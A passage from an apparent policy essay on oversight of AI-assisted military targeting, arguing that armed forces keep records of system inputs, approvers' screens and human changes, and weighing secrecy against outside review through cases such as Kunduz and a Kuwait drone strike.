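Other proposals deal with military AI more generally. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, July 2026) described steps by senators to regulate and restrict how the Pentagon develops and uses AI, and argued that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians. Oliverio reports that witnesses at the congressional hearing on 16 September said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Approval leaves a signature in the file, but an investigator also needs the system's inputs, what the approver saw on screen and the changes people made to reconstruct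 why a recommendation reached the approver and how he judged it. A law that compels the release of reports is of little use if nobody saved these records. Congress could require the armed forces to keep them for a set number of years whenever AI has helped to nominate a target.

Oversight may become more intrusive in 2027. Democrats will then control both houses of Congress and have signalled that they will investigate the conduct of the Iran war, according to International Business Times UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the department's civilian-harm work as a whole in May 2026, but anyone checking a particular strike would still need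 the file on that strike.

### Secrecy and outside review

Armed forces have good reasons to keep parts of a decision record secret. The record may reveal whose calls they can intercept. If an enemy learned that lorries at night raise a building's score, it could move its weapons by day, or send lorries to a hospital to provoke a strike. Lawyers may also write more cautiously if they expect their advice to appear in a newspaper.

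But when a military investigates itself in secret, outsiders have to trust the institution that made the mistake. Research reported in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, found that the command environment can significantly shape an investigation's scope and outcome. A retired service member told the researchers that it affects what a commander "deems worthy of inquiry". Appointing a general from outside Central Command helps, but he still works for the same defence secretary, whose order for a rapid, overwhelming campaign he may need to examine.

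Releasing findings to a few people doesn't necessarily settle a dispute. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. The Army briefed some of the families in November but did not publish its nearly 400-page report, which concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent loss of life. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* quotes survivors and relatives who dispute this, including soldiers who said they had seen intelligence that the post was on an Iranian target list. The public can't tell who is right without the underlying evidence.

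The Kunduz investigation is a better precedent. Central Command published a redacted version less than seven months after the attack, which showed that the gunship's crew had taken off without the no-strike list that would have identified the hospital. Publishing that fact exposed no secret source, and every other headquarters could learn from it what to check.

The same applies to much of what the public wants to know about Minab. The Pentagon could say how old the imagery was, whether a warning appeared on anyone's screen, what Maven contributed, and who removed or ignored a caveat, without disclosing how it gathers intelligence. Reviewers with security clearances, such as the inspector general or the staff of the armed services committees, could check the public version against the full file. They would need the power to demand the saved screens, because a summary written by the command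 could repeat the misrepresentation they are looking for.

In the case of the building near the clinic, the division can keep the intercept secret and still tell the porters' families most of what happened. It can tell them that the drone crew saw long crates, that an officer wrote that they were rocket crates, and that nobody opened the clinic's delivery records.
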